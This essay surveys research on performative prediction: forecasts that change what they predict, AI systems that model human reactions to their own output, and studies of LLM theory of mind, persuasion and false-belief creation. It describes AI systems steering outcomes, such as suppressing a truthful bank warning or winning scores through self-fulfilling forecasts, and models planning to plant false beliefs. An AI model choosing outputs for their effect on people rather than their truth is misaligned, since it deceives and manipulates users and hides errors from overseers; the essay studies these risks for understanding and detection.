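# AI systems that predict how people will respond to their predictions

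## Predictions that change what they predict

People can change a predicted event by reacting to the prediction, as when depositors hear that a bank is in trouble, voters read polls, or drivers check traffic reports. AI systems now make predictions of this kind constantly, in the form of credit scores, recommendations and answers to questions. Some of these systems may also be able to predict how people will respond to their output, which makes the problem more complicated than it was for earlier human forecasters.

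Suppose most depositors trust an AI system's forecasts of bank failures, and it predicts that a sound bank will fail within the month, perhaps because of an error in the accounts it used. The bank has good loans and enough cash for an ordinary week, but some depositors read the forecast and go to withdraw their money. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so this one has to sell assets quickly at a loss. The queue outside brings in depositors who had ignored the forecast, and by the end of the week the bank cannot pay. The forecast was wrong about the bank when it was published, but it has come true because depositors acted on it.

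If the developers score forecasts against outcomes, the bank's failure makes this one count as a success. If they retrain the system on recent cases, the data will include a bank with good loans and adequate cash that failed within a month, and the next version learns to predict trouble at similar banks. It may then publish more pessimistic forecasts for those banks, and their depositors may run too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same cycle in machine learning terms: a deployed model's predictions influence its environment, which generates new data for the next round of training.

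A weather forecast does not change the weather it predicts. People who hear that it will rain take umbrellas, but the umbrellas don't affect the rain, so the forecaster can compare the forecast with what fell and treat any difference as error. A prediction changes its own target only when people's reactions affect the quantity being predicted, which can happen with natural quantities as well as social ones. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, counts climate forecasts among the predictions that shape their own targets, since they influence policies that affect later weather.

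### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) described a run on an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and would have lasted for years, but a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and contrasted it with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet's orbit.

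Merton also saw that a self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates the error behind it, because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. His main interest was racial prejudice, where he found the same thing on a larger scale. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. With union jobs closed to them, many of these workers could not afford to turn down work as strikebreakers, and the unionists then cited the strikebreaking. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members, which is why Merton thought the exclusion came first. A statistical model fitted only to records from the years of exclusion would have found the correlation, but its cause could not have been determined from those records. The same holds for our bank forecaster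 if all its recent data come from banks whose depositors had read its forecasts.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that the belief be false to begin with. Current usage is looser and more convenient here. It calls a forecast self-fulfilling if people's knowledge of it makes the predicted event more likely. Such a forecast can still be inaccurate. For example, a published one-in-five chance that a bank will fail could set off a run that makes failure almost certain, and the forecast would then be far too low.

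A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely when people learn of it. (Merton mentioned this type in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but did not pursue it.) In the bank example, suppose the central bank reads the warning before the depositors do and lends the bank as much cash as it needs. The bank survives, and the forecast that would have destroyed it now looks mistaken. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself can therefore depend on who reads it and what they can do about it.

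Predictions in hospitals can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which may cause the death. Fybish and Susnjak also discuss models that estimate whether a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate may lead to extra follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A hospital that judged the readmission model only by its accuracy would count every readmission the model helped to prevent as an error.

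People often forecast a problem in order to prevent it, and whether the forecast came true can then be a poor measure of its worth. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about AI oracles, which are systems that answer questions about the future. Someone who asks an oracle to identify coming dangers wants people to act on its predictions and make them false.

All these cases are called performative prediction, which means that publishing or using a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning, where the standard theory had assumed that the data stay the same whichever model developers choose. In the paper's example, a lender that estimates a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and so raises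 the risk of default. The applicant may never see the estimate. The definition includes use as well as publication because a prediction can affect people through an institution's decisions, even if none of them has read or believed it.

Many small predictions can change what they predict, just as a single famous forecast can. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the economists who first worried about this problem had in mind one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas a machine learning model makes separate predictions about individuals, each of which may slightly change one person's behaviour. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic predictions tend to have the opposite effect. If a service reports that a road is clear,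 drivers switch to it and it fills up.

Some of those economists thought this problem could not be solved. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would set off reactions that invalidated it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under certain conditions a forecaster can allow for the reaction and publish a figure that turns out to be correct. Their results assume that the forecaster has some idea of how people will react.

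### What a model of people adds

A system can influence what it predicts without representing that influence. The bank forecaster might calculate probabilities from balance sheets without representing how depositors respond to its forecasts, which would still affect what depositors do.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes and wants, and to predict its behaviour from that. The term comes from a paper on chimpanzees by the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978). They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and inferring them helps predict what others will do. In the bank example, a system with this ability could work out that a depositor who thinks the bank is sound will still withdraw her savings if she expects everyone else to withdraw theirs.

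A broader term, *response model*, covers any part of a system, explicit or learned, that predicts how people will react to the system's own output. A crude response model needs no theory of mind. It could roughly estimate the effect of the next warning from past warnings and the withdrawals that followed them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) takes a statistical approach of this sort. It treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention in a causal system and studies how the outcome depends on the prediction. A purely statistical response model may fail when circumstances change. If the government starts to guarantee deposits, estimates based on past withdrawals will overstate the reaction, while a system that represents why depositors run could infer that most of them no longer have a reason to.

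With a response model, the forecaster can predict the effect of its own output. If it announces that the bank is sound, depositors stay and the bank survives. If it announces that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, so either announcement would come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that when a predictor's score depends on what actually happens, it can, at least in principle, get a better score by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. Some consideration other than accuracy therefore has to determine which answer the system should publish.

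Steering means choosing an output for its effect on people or events rather than for its truth. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the word in a closely related sense. In their account, a model can achieve low error by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state where the model's errors are smaller. Steering need not be malicious. A system is steering if it finds a serious shortfall in a bank's accounts but reports that all is well because a truthful report would start a bank run, and many people might approve of that.

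*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the spectator's skill of predicting what a person will do from planning theory of mind, which is using a model of someone's beliefs and wants to choose actions that will change them. A persuader with this ability can ask "if I say X, what impact will that have on my target?" and choose X accordingly. The two skills can draw on the same knowledge. For example, the prediction "Depositors will run if they read this" becomes part of a plan only when the expected run is the reason for publishing.

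Researchers often call such behaviour strategic, meaning that a system's outputs depend on their expected or past effects. The term does not imply that the system has consciousness, feelings or secret wishes. One can call a chess program's move strategic when it gives up its queen for a better position several moves later, without taking a view on whether the program has experiences. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define a predictor as non-strategic if its prior assumptions, model class and data determine its outputs, and no preference about the downstream effects of its answers influences them.

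The choosing can also happen outside the system. Suppose the developers of the bank forecaster run two versions for a year and keep whichever makes fewer errors. One version publishes very confident warnings, and some of the banks it names fail because of them. Those failures count as correct predictions, so this version may win even though neither version represents depositors. The developers have then unintentionally selected outputs for their effects, and I would still count the result as steering in the sense that matters for the depositors.

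### Three questions

A system that can predict how people will react does not necessarily manipulate them. Whether it does depends on three separate questions, which require different evidence.

Tests of how well a system predicts people's beliefs and behaviour provide evidence about whether it can model their reactions to its predictions. This ability is not alarming by itself. A useful forecast of a bank run, or of an epidemic that the public will read about in the news, has to take reactions into account. Bengio and colleagues want their proposed predictor to forecast the planning and deception of other agents, as well as the consequences of its own deployed answers. They claim it can do so without selecting answers for the sake of those consequences.

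Whether a system is rewarded for using its model of how people respond depends on how it is scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a system that forecasts stock prices and is scored against the market price after traders have acted on the forecast. If the system predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may quickly go bankrupt and the forecast will score well. Such a system has both the ability to affect the world and an incentive to do so. The paper contrasts it with a system whose training answers come from a source that its outputs cannot affect. This training gives the system no incentive to influence anything, and after deployment it continues to predict as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, whether or not they do. It could still set off a bank run, but it would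 have gained nothing in training from doing so. Developers can also reward a system for clicks, profits or user approval, which may give it reasons to influence people that have little to do with accuracy.

An incentive to steer outcomes does not guarantee that a system will do so. The reward may be too weak to matter, or training may never have come across outputs that earn it. Steering is also hard to detect, because a single case looks much the same whatever the cause. If a system correctly forecasts that a bank will fail, it may have spotted a weak bank, it may have been mistaken about a sound bank that then failed because of the forecast, or it may have issued the warning because similar warnings had earned reward before. Telling these apart requires some idea of what would have happened with a different forecast, or with none. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for outcomes that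 a system reliably brings about and that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. One failed bank could not show this, but a long run of failures among banks that independent auditors had judged sound would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the warnings stopped once the developers no longer scored the system on what happened next.

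## How well language models represent other people's minds

A language model could predict people's reactions in several ways, some of which require much less understanding than others. Moore and colleagues distinguish three abilities. Associative theory of mind links cues to behaviour. A bank forecaster with this ability might have learned that withdrawals tend to follow headlines containing the word "insolvent". Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and wants as the causes of behaviour, which would let a forecaster allow for a new deposit guarantee. Planning theory of mind uses this causal knowledge during an interaction, for example by asking a worried depositor what she has heard and then choosing the fact most likely to reassure her.

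In ordinary situations, all three abilities might yield the same prediction. A test can distinguish them only if it creates a situation in which their predictions differ, and the best-known test does not.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists developed the false-belief test for young children in the 1980s. In a famous version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has not distinguished where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

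A model can answer correctly without attributing any belief to Sally, though. Moore and colleagues point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer. Language models' training text also probably contains many versions of the story, which gives them an advantage. Early studies found that models could pass written versions of the test, but later studies found that slight changes to the story made their answers unreliable. Passing therefore shows only that a model can associate cues with behaviour, although the model may be capable of more.

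The test also differs from forecasting because nothing the model says can affect Sally, whereas a forecaster's readers may react to what it publishes.

### Knowing and acting

A model may answer questions about beliefs correctly and then fail to use the answers. *SimpleToM* (2024) reported this gap in the leading models of its time, using short everyday stories in which a character lacks some information. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model can be asked whether she knows that the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or put it back, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. The first question tests whether the model recognises her mental state, while the other two require it to apply what it has recognised.

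*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on the SimpleToM questions. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers to each question would have scored about 50%. The model may have done worse than that because it predicted what someone who had read the whole story would do.

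Much of this failure was easy to repair. When the prompt reminded Llama of the character's mental state, its score for predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%, and brief extra training on related questions brought it to 69.7%. A low score under ordinary prompting may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. Other remedies had mixed effects. Worked examples raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also does not appear on every benchmark. On one about mental states that change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the recognition questions.

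Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) take the objection further in *Position*, arguing that most benchmarks test only whether a model can predict what others will do, not whether it can adapt its behaviour to them. Many open models in their study predicted a partner's behaviour well but responded to it badly, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness in GPT-4o-mini, which they tested in November 2024. When asked what a character would do on hearing "Can you open the window?", the model often picked an action that did not fit what the characters believed about the window.

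All these models were small or are now old, and GPT-5 does better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two games between August and October 2025. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The employer adapts to what the player seems to expect, so a good player has to consider how each choice will affect the employer's next move.

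With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds and earned much less than people. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move and then used that prediction to select the best reply, its earnings no longer differed significantly from people's. This looks like the same gap between knowing and acting, with a similar remedy. But the explanation may not be so simple, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more under this procedure even though its predictions were worse than chance. GPT-5 matched people without this help. It also did better than people at rock-paper-scissors, where its scores rose as its opponents reasoned more deeply, while people's scores fell.

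Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of play to these choices. The one that best fitted GPT-5 in the inspection game includes a term for how a player's own move affects the opponent's next move. GPT-5 therefore played as if it had a response model, at least for this opponent. The fit was imperfect: simulations based on it reproduced GPT-5's earnings but not how often it switched between working and shirking. Nor can a fit to behaviour establish what happens inside the network. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that language models in general understand others without acting on that understanding.

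### Persuading a bot and persuading people

Moore and colleagues designed a game in which a persuader has to change a target's mind about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and has to get the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target does not know four of the effects and initially favours C. A target that knew all nine would choose B, so the persuader loses by disclosing everything. The persuader wins by disclosing two particular facts that make A look better than C, while withholding the facts that favour B.

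Which facts the persuader should disclose depends on what the target already knows and what it values. The persuader can read both on the screen in the revealed condition, but has to find them out through conversation in the hidden condition.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal that best matched its assigned values, given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The experiment compared the April 2025 version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with 124 people, with about 200 games in each condition. When the persuader could see the bot's values and knowledge, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When the persuader could not see them, o3 won 6% and people won 29%.

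Chance performance in this game is low. A persuader who disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The factor before the brackets is the probability of disclosing neither of the two facts that would ruin the attempt. The expression in brackets is the probability that n disclosures drawn from the seven harmless facts include both necessary ones. The product peaks at about 7.5% when n = 6. In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts per game on average. The formula gives about 7.4% for five facts, so o3's success rate was roughly what random disclosure would achieve. People disclosed only 2.5 facts per game and asked more questions, 6.1 compared with o3's 4.7.

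The other two experiments replaced the bot with people. In one, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the other, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

| Target | Target's values and knowledge | Games won by o3 | Games won by human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
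| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition but not in the hidden one. The samples were also small. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and in the experiment with people's own values, the researchers excluded 224 of 422 games because the target's initial choice did not fit their survey answers. The safest conclusion is that o3 persuaded people at least as well as ordinary people did, and clearly better than chance, even when nobody had told it what its targets knew or wanted.

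In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game about the target's knowledge or values and disclosed 4.4 facts. It won 51% of these games. Moore and colleagues calculated that it would have won 2% if the bot had made the choice after the same conversations.

Judged by their assigned values, the human targets never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so the data do not support the idea that they were simply gullible. In some games, an option was better for both sides than the target's initial choice, and people were more willing than the bot to switch to it. They also volunteered information about what they wanted, so the persuader did not have to ask. When targets acted on their own values, persuaders could try to change those values as well. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide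 problems, apparently to make the target care less about having such controls.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between persuasive tactics and results, whereas people can also use a causal model of the target. They acknowledge other explanations for its failure against the bot. o3 may have planned poorly over multiple steps, lost track of what it had learned, or been poorly suited to a conversation partner far less helpful than most people. When o3 could see the target's values and knowledge, it was good at working out which facts would change a choice, but it was bad at finding these out from an unhelpful target. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had failed in the same way. Models released since April 2025 may do better.

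Real systems often do not need to find these things out, because people tell chatbots what they want and what worries them, and recommendation feeds build models of their users from what they click on. The revealed condition, where o3 beat human persuaders in all three experiments, may therefore be closer than the hidden condition to how companies use these systems.

### Arranging what others see

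A system can also change beliefs by controlling what people observe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally story by asking models to create a character's belief instead of reporting it. The models could not argue with the characters and could only move people and objects. For example, a task might require Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and move the laptop to reception while she is away. Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

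Each of six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted the same 600 between them. GPT-5 (August 2025 version) succeeded on about 80% of all the tasks and about 80% of the 440 that involved a false belief. On those 440, people succeeded on 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, succeeded on one. The people had first passed two practice tasks, and they used a drag-and-drop display because people in a pilot had done poorly with a text version.

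True beliefs were easier to produce than false ones, for people as well as models. The difference was small for GPT-5, which achieved roughly 88% of the true-belief goals and 80% of the false-belief ones. The gap in scores probably reflects difficulty and not any reluctance to deceive, since producing a false belief means hiding something from someone, which takes more planning. Even Claude 3 Haiku achieved nearly nine in ten of the true-belief goals, which suggests that many of them required little understanding of anyone's mind. Slater and colleagues call the gap a positive signal for alignment, since models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones, but this seems too hopeful.

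The study also allows a comparison of knowing and acting, because each task had a matching set of questions about a finished story. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the familiar gap between the two. It answered the questions correctly but failed to produce the beliefs in 172 cases, and did the reverse in only 26. GPT-5 showed no such gap, with 62 cases of correct answers but failed actions and 74 of the reverse.

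GPT-5's success here is consistent with o3's failure in the persuasion game. The characters in these tasks believe exactly what they see and go wherever the model sends them, so the model has nothing to find out about them. The tasks are more like the revealed condition, in which o3 also did well, and they do not test whether GPT-5 could discover a stranger's beliefs by asking questions. Because the researchers assigned every goal, the results are also no evidence of when a model would try to create a false belief on its own.

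### Influence without a theory of the mind

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B further to predict human choices, using Psych-101, a collection of people's decisions in psychology experiments. They present the resulting model, also called Centaur, as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises this claim but accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and the same method could model almost any behavioural data.

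This is a serious criticism of Centaur as psychology, but it does little to address worries about the model's possible uses. A response model does not have to capture how people think, so a company could build one by training a similar model on what people did after reading its forecasts. Centaur itself is not a response model, because it predicts choices in experiments rather than reactions to its own output.

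The evidence on persuasion also covers newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, on several AI systems from 2024 to 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did and 5.6 points further than the top performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research.

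The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. In the first experiment, it had averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster rather than from better insight into the listener. This fits what o3 did in the persuasion game, where it disclosed many facts and asked few questions.

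The limited AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which the speed and length of its responses cannot explain. It may have chosen better arguments or adapted them to the listener, but the experiment was not designed to measure theory of mind. The AI also influenced people's actions, as well as the opinions they reported in surveys. In the final experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

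In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. The results therefore show what the systems can do, but not whether training, for instance on users' approval, would give a system an incentive to persuade without instructions.

A weak score on a theory-of-mind test does not show that a system is harmless, because a system can influence people without an explicit model of their minds. o3 won only 6% of its games when success depended on discovering what the bot knew and valued, so a developer who used that test as a safety check would have judged it a poor manipulator. But it won 51% of its games against people when their values and knowledge were equally hidden. Developers who want to know how much influence a system has need to measure how far it changes what people believe and do, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

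## How people behave once they have seen a prediction

A prediction can change what people do even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) report four online studies of this with 1,305 people. They told participants that an AI had predicted their next choice, but revealed the prediction only after the choice was made. The AI had not analysed anyone, so any effect came from what people believed about it.

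### One box or two

The choice comes from Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. The participant takes either Box B alone (one-boxing) or both Box A and Box B (two-boxing). Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The prediction fixes the contents of Box B before she chooses, so her choice cannot change them.

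| Participant's choice | AI predicted one-boxing | AI predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Two-boxing pays $1 more whatever the AI predicted. The argument for one-boxing is that the choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. On this reasoning, a participant who thinks the AI will predict her correctly with probability p expects 3p dollars from one-boxing and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from two-boxing, so one-boxing is better if p is greater than two-thirds.

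In the first study, which had 200 participants, 41% one-boxed when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined what was in Box B. In the second, with 601 participants, the figures were 45% for an AI and 15% for a random generator. Some participants in the second study first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck and was told to end by saying it knew what they would do. The conversation made no significant difference, and 42% of these participants one-boxed. Across the two studies, the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

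Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with what they would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes. The range is wide because the loss depends on the prediction. One-boxers get $3 instead of $4 if the AI always predicts one-boxing, and nothing instead of $1 if it always predicts two-boxing. If the AI had been a very accurate predictor, one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers.

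In the third study, 303 people faced similar choices in hypothetical stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere, and she has to decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra opportunity in 10.6% of cases when the story mentioned no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had, so the effect is not limited to AI.

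Naito and Shirado think the AI made people more likely to treat their own choice as evidence of what it had predicted. Their data only partly support this. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is too low to justify one-boxing even by that reasoning, though some individuals will have estimated it higher. One-boxers also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than two-boxers did.

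Some one-boxers were trying to outwit the AI. One assumed that it would predict she would be risk-averse and take both boxes, so she took only Box B. This was a mistake, because Box B would be empty if the AI had made that prediction. Three of the six explanations that Naito and Shirado quote from one-boxers are of this type. The one-boxers therefore include some people who went along with the AI and some who defied it, and the percentages do not show how many there were of each.

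### Repeating the prediction

In the fourth study, 201 people made the same choice five times, and learned after each round what the AI had predicted and what they had earned. The AI predicted one-boxing every time for about half of them and two-boxing every time for the rest. Its overall accuracy was bound to start near 50%, because the two groups made similar choices in the first round but received opposite predictions.

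One-boxing stayed roughly constant among participants the AI predicted would one-box. Among those it predicted would two-box, one-boxing fell to 30.6% by the last round, so that prediction became more accurate. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Participants' estimates of its accuracy averaged about 58% and did not rise.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which seems right, but faith in AI may have had little to do with it. When the AI predicted two-boxing, anyone who one-boxed earned nothing, and people might stop relying on any box that keeps turning out to be empty. One-boxers in the other group earned $3 each time, so they had less obvious reason to switch, even though they could have had $4. No group played five rounds with a random generator, so the study cannot separate the effect of the prediction from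 the effect of the money.

The distinction matters more for psychology than for judging the AI. The prediction determined the payoffs, and the payoffs led more people to do what the AI had predicted. A lender's estimate of default risk can work the same way.

### Telling people how generous they will be

In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), unlike Naito and Shirado, showed participants the current prediction before they chose. They used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger, who has no say. Each of the 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2, to divide.

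They trained a simple classifier on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games. It used details such as age, education and income to predict whether a person would give 0–50, 51–100 or 101–200 points, and it was right 61.7% of the time on data held back from training. One group of participants saw a message such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points" before they decided. A control group knew about the classifier but received no prediction. An earlier participant who regularly used AI tools had decided whether people in a third group should see their predictions.

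Participants showed no statistically significant tendency to conform to the predictions by giving amounts in the predicted range, or to rebel by giving amounts outside it. Gorny and colleagues had registered this test in advance and expected rebellion. The predictions were right for 460 of the 754 participants (61%), so there is no sign that people's reactions made the classifier much less accurate.

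People who saw a prediction did become less generous, however, giving 31.5% of their points on average, compared with 35.8% in the control group. Results from the third group make it doubtful that this was a milder form of rebellion. In that group, people whose overseer had withheld the prediction gave the least, about 29%, and they could not have been defying a prediction they never saw. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were reacting to unkind treatment by the overseer.

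The best evidence of defiance comes from people who scored above the median for reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when it seems threatened. When they saw the AI's prediction, their gifts fell an average of 3.6 percentage points further below the predicted range than those of similar people who saw none. People with lower scores showed no significant effect. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. People in this game also kept more money if they gave less than the AI predicted, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would still defy a prediction if it cost them money.

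### False popularity

Predictions about what other people like can have a much clearer effect. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, set up an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The researchers showed participants a false popularity ranking, with unpopular songs presented as popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking did not come true for the market as a whole, so it was only partly self-fulfilling.

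*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation of how such rankings work. It uses data from a music market with 14,000 users and separates the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only the decision to try it. A high ranking gets a song more listeners, some of whom will download it, but it does not seem to make those listeners like the song more. A false ranking can therefore help a bad song a great deal while good songs go unheard, but people who do try a good song can still like it.

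*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a false ranking might eventually correct itself. If enough people ignore the ranking at the start and choose the best option, that option gains popularity, which gives later people a reason to choose it too.

People may also correct some false signals and accept others. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who took more than 100,000 comments on a website and randomly gave some of them a fake positive or negative vote. Later users were more likely to vote for comments with a fake positive vote, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Comments with a fake negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough extra positive votes to cancel the effect. A system trained on such ratings would therefore learn more errors that raise a comment's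 rating than errors that lower it.

### Why people follow some predictions and defy others

None of these experiments varied everything that might matter, so comparisons between them are tentative. Trust in a predictor seems to affect how strongly people react to a prediction more than whether they follow or defy it. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which Hannah and colleagues told participants that a personality test had predicted which of two card designs they would choose. Participants who heard that the predictions had medium or high accuracy went against them more often than those who heard that the accuracy was low. Participants received a flat payment, so going against a prediction did not reduce their pay.

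People may also respond differently when the prediction is about themselves. A listener can learn something useful from a download count about songs she has not heard, and she can follow it without feeling that anyone has restricted her freedom. But she learns little from a prediction of her own generosity that she could not work out herself. Gorny and colleagues suggest that people value believing in their own free will. If so, even a correct prediction gives them a reason to do something else. This would fit the results for people with high reactance, but the song and dictator experiments differ in too many other ways to test this idea.

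Outside the laboratory, people's response to a prediction may depend most on what they gain or lose by defying it. A driver who hears that most cars will take the motorway can save time by taking another road. The employee in the inspection game, described in the previous section, earns more if the employer cannot predict when she will shirk. Bank depositors have the opposite incentive. A depositor who ignores a forecast of failure may lose her savings if there is a run, and gains very little if there isn't.

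### Why a good record does not vindicate the predictor

The AI in Naito and Shirado's fourth study would have seemed, from its results, to be getting better at predicting people. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) explains why checking predictions against outcomes fails in such cases. People usually notice a bad prediction because it turns out false, but when a prediction is self-fulfilling, the mistake stays hidden because, as Merton saw, nobody has a reason to look for it. King and Mertens call these mistakes "errors without error signals".

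In one example, three police captains use the same software to predict where crime will be high, but a bug has made its predictions random. The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it, and after a month she is pleased with the software. The second rotates her officers through the predicted areas without changing how many are on patrol. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and realises that something is wrong. The third keeps her officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress, so they record less crime there, and she too has a reason to investigate.

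All three captains received equally worthless predictions, but how accurate the software seemed depended on how they used them. The first captain's officers may have changed only how much crime the police recorded, not how much people committed. If she relies on the software more, she will produce more evidence in its favour, and checking its record more carefully won't show her that the predictions are worthless.

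A comparison group can reveal the problem, provided that nobody acts on the predictions for that group. King and Mertens discuss a 1968 school experiment in which Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make great progress. In fact, the researchers had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than those of their classmates. Psychologists have argued ever since about how large such effects are, but because the selection was random, the test could not explain the difference. A school that didn't know about the random selection could have taken the same results as proof that the test worked.

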